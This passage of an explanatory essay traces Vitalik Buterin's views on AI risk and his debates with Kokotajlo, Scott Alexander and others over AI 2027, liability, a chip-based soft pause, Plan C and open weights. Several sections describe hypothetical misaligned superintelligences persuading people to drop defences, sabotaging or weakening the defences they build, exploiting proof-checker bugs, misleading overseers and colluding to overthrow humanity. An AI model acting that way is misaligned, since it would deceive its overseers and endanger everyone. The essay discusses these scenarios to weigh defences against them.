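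That September, Buterin himself described the transition as the main problem, after Liron Shapira, an investor who comments on AI risk, gave even odds that AI would undermine confidence in Bitcoin's security and halve its price within two years. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reported that Buterin took the opposite side and said he was in effect already betting on it, with about 90% of his wealth in this position. He called the chance of a break in Bitcoin's hash functions or proof-of-work system "tiny", and expected Bitcoin to cope well with any problem that did not require social consensus. His holdings show that he is sincere, though a founder of Ethereum would probably own a lot of ether anyway. His estimate left out the elliptic-curve signatures that Justin Drake, a month later, expected AI to break. Replacing them would require social consensus, because Bitcoin's users would have to agree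 on a new method and on what to do about coins whose owners never moved them.

### An AI on the user's side

If Consensus-1 could persuade people not to build defences, it would not need to defeat any. Buterin feared that a critical mass of people might come to see protection against AI as unnecessary and anyone working on it as a criminal. He hoped that a more fragmented internet would make it harder to persuade everyone at once. He also wanted people to have AI that runs on their own devices and serves their interests. In Taiwan, the Message Checker app already scans messages on users' phones for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Unlike Community Notes, which shows everyone the same correction, a personal assistant could learn which tricks work on its owner. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyser only slightly less intelligent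 than the persuader.

A phone is unlikely to hold an analyser that good. In Buterin's experiments in April 2026, models on a powerful laptop lagged well behind the best commercial ones. Running a model locally keeps its owner's conversations private but doesn't make the model loyal to the owner, because its loyalties depend on its training. In his line-by-line commentary, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) pointed out that in the race ending nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

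Buterin conceded that universal adoption would be very difficult. He suggested that if everything important happened within a single election cycle, it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and a few key programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo asked where their trustworthy analysers would come from. In AI 2027, the only company close to OpenBrain is its Chinese rival DeepCent, which has raced just as hard and has its own misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. American leaders would not trust DeepCent's analysers anyway, and Kokotajlo thought they would be right not to. This is a strong objection to the third precondition, because a second AI is of little use as a check if it has the same goals as the first.

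Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, raised a related doubt under Kokotajlo's post, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk them out of it. His example suggests that companies release persuasive AI well before anyone builds the protection against it, though it doesn't show that such protection is impossible.

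### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo thought humanity could have a cure for ageing and still be defenceless. He imagined OpenBrain and DeepCent buying up or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all new technology would come from AIs working together towards goals that humans don't share. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote that these AIs would also be building the defences that d/acc calls for. If a defence threatened their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Another commenter, Viliam, gave the example of a filter that stops every virus except one.

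This is the most damaging reply because, if it is correct, the first precondition is false and the other two are less likely to hold. A city that buys its drones, sensors and software from Consensus-1 does not have an independent defence, even if the mayor gives the orders. Consensus-1 could leave flaws in the city's security software and bias the assistants that residents rely on for advice.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson defended Buterin by arguing that people might notice the sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for another 50, and treat any excellent idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo answered that the AIs could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, and that people would not agree on what the omission meant. He said that OpenAI was also not pursuing the best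 reforms to prevent concentrated power, and hardly anyone took this as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, replied that a whole company of suspicious employees would have far more influence than a few outside critics. Kokotajlo agreed, but he expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust their AI, in which case they would probably never run Davidson's test.

Formal verification offers a partial answer that neither of them raised, because a small program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Thane Ruthenis, discussing bargains with a superintelligence under the same post, argued that the superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what a verified tool does. People could examine a very small checker thoroughly, but they would still have to understand what the proof shows.

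Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how close behind a friendly AI would need to be. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that. Davidson replied that six months mattered little when rolling out physical infrastructure would take years. At the speed in the scenario, a single copy of the AI could do 1,200 years of thinking in six months, which might well be enough to invent a weapon the defender had never considered. But that thinking would not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting, so Davidson's point is stronger for robot armies than for hacking or persuasion.

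Having several AIs would not help much if they worked together against humans. Finnveden argued that misaligned superintelligences would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and share the gains, and Demski noted that even thousands of companies would be training their systems with similar methods on similar data. Davidson thought that one AI might expose the others in return for a reward, since humans can back their promises with courts and contracts. Finnveden doubted that people would offer a large enough reward. This matters for the first precondition, because buying security from several suppliers protects a country only if those suppliers' AIs don't collude.

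Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, and said that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he did not think the preconditions would prevent defeat. France, for example, might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Finnveden thought the first precondition partly answered this, since it would mean that no single AI was in charge of even the American military, and suggested that the government might buy from several companies anyway. Kokotajlo thought it would prioritize speed and choose a supplier it already trusted. He accepted most of the essay's policy conclusions but doubted that protecting people from attacks could always replace catching the attackers. He observed that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body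 armour for everyone isn't feasible.

Demski's remaining objection was that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans could describe. Buterin can't rule out every attack by refuting one, but clean air and verified code would also block many attacks that nobody has thought of. His reasoning shows that a hostile superintelligence would not automatically cause extinction, because the result would also depend on how far behind everyone else was and what they had built by then. But it gives no way to estimate a defence's chance of success. Buterin called both his own arguments and AI 2027 speculative. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own scenario running to about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the analysers, because nobody would be able to build them before 2028 and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be working against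 anyone who tried.

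## Proposals for slowing AI and sharing control of it, 2025 to 2026

Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could build the defences in time. In *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin called a similar objection to his 2023 essay the most compelling criticism he had received. People in AI safety thought d/acc would be a fine plan if there were 50 years to carry it out. But if AI was three years from matching humans and superintelligence was another three years off, they argued, speeding up good technology would not be enough. Governments would also have to slow dangerous technology, with rules that might upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered no specific strategy for this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

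Buterin asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away. He worried that rules go out of date quickly. SB-1047, for example, a failed California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a top-quality model for about $6 million, and OpenAI's o1 shifted spending from training models to running them. He also thought that militaries were the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and governments normally exempt their militaries from safety rules.

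### Liability

Buterin's first proposal was liability, which lets people sue whoever harms them and doesn't require legislators to predict which technology will be dangerous. He wanted much of it to fall on users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who could lose a lawsuit would prefer AI that follows their instructions closely to systems that act on their own. He compared the closely controlled kind to a mecha suit for the mind. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also make developers liable, as well as the deployers that offer AI as a service. He described this as a tax on control. A company may build something it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, it must use part of that control for the public's purposes.

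Buterin's least familiar idea was to make people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe. Every laboratory and data centre would then have a reason to improve its security before an attack. But the rule would also punish victims of hacking, and a small clinic can't defend itself as well as a large cloud company. Buterin warned against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

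Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. If the damage is human extinction, no one will be left to enforce liability. Buterin acknowledged that liability does little to restrain militaries and others who are effectively above the law.

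### The soft pause

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thought a year of wartime urgency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Governments could prepare by requiring owners to register AI hardware and prove where it is. He also outlined a cryptographic version:

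1. Manufacturers fit each industrial AI chip with a secure component that recognizes the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
2. Every week, the three bodies sign a permit for that week. The permit doesn't name any particular chip.
3. Each chip checks for all three signatures and stops if any is missing.

Because every chip accepts the same permit, signatures that keep an army's data centre running will work for everyone else too. To stop the three bodies from secretly passing a permit to a favoured user, a chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. An ordinary legal order to shut down is much easier to apply selectively, since a government can exempt its armed forces.

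Buterin argued that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices, and he expected the inconvenience of getting a signature online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to laptops.

However, the signatures would control only chips that have the lock. Buterin proposed fitting it to newly produced hardware, but it could cut the world's computing power by 99% only if chips with the lock supplied 99% of that power. A state could exempt its military, which he wants to prevent, by keeping enough older chips, making its own without the lock, or learning to remove it. Because the chips need all three signatures, any one body could also halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign or losing its key.

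Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same result needs a sixth of the computing power a year later. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut in about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6) and a hundredfold cut in about 2.6 years. This is a rough calculation, not Buterin's, and it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace during the pause. If they did, efficiency would rise 36-fold in two years. With a tenfold cut, developers could by then train models well beyond those from before the pause. With a hundredfold cut, they would still be behind, but they would have the full 36-fold gain as soon as the chips were turned back on.

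Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. This suggests that a limit on hardware would leave the main source of progress in place. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, a soft pause would also slow those discoveries and hold AI back for longer than the calculation implies.

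A pause would also slow the defenders. Buterin's reply to AI 2027 relied on capable AI to verify code and help install protection against disease, and an all-or-nothing cut in computing power would stop most of that work as well as dangerous AI work. A pause would therefore help most with tasks that people can do without much AI, such as fitting filters and replacing old equipment. In an emergency, though, the cut would limit how many copies of a runaway AI could run at once, which Buterin thought could decide a fast-moving fight. He called both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he expected a laptop to do within five years what a supercomputer can do now.

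States would have to agree to all this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin wanted the same limits for everyone, because he thought Aschenbrenner's plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. By August 2026, preparing to slow AI had support inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that employees had called for the ability to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had written that the world would need this at some point. But OpenAI hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", whereas Buterin would give the keys to international bodies.

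### Wider access and the July 2025 conclusions

In his July 2025 essay on AI 2027, Buterin said he thought superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. Inspectors could verify it with some of the same secure hardware that protects against hackers. He insisted that it cover militaries too, because progress confined to them might be more dangerous than progress in the open. He also supported transparency rules for AI companies, and alignment research as long as it didn't become a way to make models more powerful.

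Buterin went further than before in supporting broad access to AI. He argued that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so spreading the technology helps preserve a balance of power. This was his reply to the many people who oppose open-weight models because they think defence is hopeless and a well-meaning developer must therefore reach superintelligence first. He favoured initiatives such as Public AI, partly so that the people who run infrastructure would have the tools to respond quickly. But he did not think that making a model open alone justified advancing the frontier faster.

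One policy cannot easily slow the leading AI developers and also help everyone else catch up. If two companies each lose 90% of their computing power, the ratio between them stays the same. The exemption for consumer hardware would help small users a little, but closing the gap between large developers would require a treaty to set different limits for them. That would be harder to reconcile with Buterin's wish to restrict everyone equally.

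Buterin also became more suspicious of the race against China. He argued that if one country or company dominated AI and its system was misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist. He saw no clear way for humanity to stop depending on a single superintelligent mind, even in the happier ending of AI 2027, where America slows down in time to make its AI safe. He concluded that a dangerous race was another reason for well-meaning people not to join a leading company to help it win.

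### Plan C and the choice to leave

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, took nearly the opposite view in *Against SURA*, published around the start of November 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals continue, that employees should quit even if they work on alignment at the most responsible company, and that countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

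Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes would have to come from Plan C. Under Plan C, as Buterin summarizes it, companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and turn all their effort to making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Alexander thinks SURA would ruin Plan C and might make a global pause less likely.

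In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argued that a lead might matter because monitoring a model carefully or delaying its release takes money and time, which a company can spare more easily if nobody is close behind. If the leaders stopped, in his view, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

Other writers thought Alexander had chosen an unusually rigid version of stopping. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposed that a company could pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no other company paused. He argued that this would be easier to arrange than a conditional agreement, which requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another. Mowshowitz agreed with Alexander that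 Plan C might be needed, but tentatively expected moderate forms of SURA to improve its chances.

Buterin (2026) joined the argument on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA*, stating only "medium confidence" in his position. He described SURA more narrowly than Alexander did, as advice to someone who believes their company is recklessly building a technology that could end the world. The advice is to leave at once and tell the media and governments why. By this definition, an employee could follow SURA without believing that their country should stop regardless of what China does.

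Buterin had admired Alexander since his teens and based his criticism on Alexander's earlier essays. In one of them, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin drew a broader rule from this, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He suggested that both sides in an ordinary conflict may have equally good reasons to think they are right, and illustrated this with a Chinese podcast about a bitter dispute over Bitcoin's design. A plan that lets whoever feels most responsible race for power does badly by this rule, because many groups feel responsible.

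EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarizes his argument that if several companies adopted Plan C, each might come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and a year ahead of company C. If A and B trust each other, they can pause together for up to a year before C catches up. If A doesn't trust B, it has only three months. Buterin worries that the pressure to stay ahead would encourage secrecy and leave fewer companies trusting one another, which would use up the time Plan C is supposed to provide.

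Alexander accepted this risk in a reply that *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quoted at length. He still preferred a mutual pause, or failing that, a pause among the careful companies. But if both failed, he saw no reason for the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert Ukraine's army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answered with analogies in which the better side creates the same danger as its rivals. In one, a militia plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would have good reason to arrest the militia too.

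Pace's comparison fits Plan C better than the nuclear one does, because a country can keep a nuclear arsenal for decades without using it, whereas Plan C ends with the release of a superintelligence. But the comparison doesn't settle what to do while the cartels are still winning. That depends on how much safer a careful winner would be and how much stopping would help bring about a global pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if a careless company wins, 30% if a careful one wins and 5% under a global pause. If a pause is otherwise impossible, the careful company should stop only if doing so creates at least a 44% chance of one. If its victory would cut the risk only to 45%, an 11% chance is enough. Someone who doubts that any company can align a superintelligence in a hurry will therefore find stopping much more attractive.

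An individual resignation is a smaller decision, because one person rarely determines who wins. It might draw attention to the danger, or remove someone who would have objected to a reckless release. According to EconoTimes, Buterin presented SURA as one of several options, which included working purely on social benefits or leaving the field quietly.

### Open weights and divided control

Buterin differed further from Alexander in his sympathy for companies, in China and elsewhere, that publish their models' weights. Critics call some of these companies "distillation attackers" because they train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a label Buterin found hard to take seriously. He thought that if AI turns out to be comparable to the industrial revolution, it is natural to want all humanity to share it, and to object when a small group in one country decides who gets second-class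 access. He also doubted the leading companies' promises to share their wealth. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported his argument that such plans might mainly benefit the companies' own countries and leave most people elsewhere without a legally binding claim.

Publishing a model's weights secures people's access more firmly than a promise can, because a company or government can't take back copies already on people's computers. For the same reason, nobody can recall a model after discovering that it helps people make weapons. Buterin had acknowledged in *d/acc* that people can retrain an open model to do what its developer had forbidden, and he called the effort involved only a "speed-bump". Mowshowitz warned in December 2026 that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have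 a large lead. Such a lead gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities, provided the leading companies share their tools with the defenders.

Buterin's case for open weights is much stronger for computer security than for biology. An open model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a developer can send out a patch within days. A model that helps someone design a pathogen helps defenders much less, because they may need years to improve ventilation or test a vaccine. Wide release also weakens a later pause, since people could keep running published models on the consumer hardware that Buterin would exempt.

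He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", a way to share control of a model without publishing anything. As EconoTimes described it, the holders would physically divide the model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organization had the complete set. In a simple version, one country would hold the first half of the model's layers and another the second half. Each request would pass through both, and either country could refuse to take part. Answers would be slower, and the countries would still have to agree on who may use the model and for what.

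Splitting a powerful AI's weights among several parties would make it harder for one company or government to seize the AI. It would not make the AI safe, because a misaligned model gives the same answers wherever its parts are stored. A country that received enough of the model's answers could also undermine the arrangement through distillation, by training an imitation that it would fully control.

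### How Buterin's view changed

Buterin's position changed most on slowing AI. In November 2023 he suggested that people might prefer a ban on the most advanced research, but he had no plan for one. By January 2025 he had proposed liability and the soft pause, and in July 2025 he favoured a hardware treaty. In November 2026 he defended people who stop work without waiting for governments to agree.

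Buterin also came to put more weight on open models. In January 2025 he expected the most powerful models to stay closed and thought liability could work if they did. Six months later he treated wider access as part of the defence, and by late 2026 he openly sympathized with the companies that provided it.

This reflects a change in Buterin's view of competition between AIs. In 2023 he doubted that a balance among several systems would last. In July 2025 he called the leader's power over everyone else "a knob" that people could adjust. He did not explain why his earlier calculation about faster-than-exponential progress no longer worried him. But he had always thought that a balance would take deliberate effort, and he now wanted governments and developers to make it.

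Buterin has consistently distrusted any single controller of AI. In 2023 he opposed an international consortium because it might become a world government. In January 2025 he rejected an American lead that would let Washington dictate terms to China, and that July he warned against relying on one dominant AI even if its makers believed it was aligned. By November 2026 he was making the same objection to companies that shared his fear of superintelligence, and to a plan whose best-known defender was one of his heroes.
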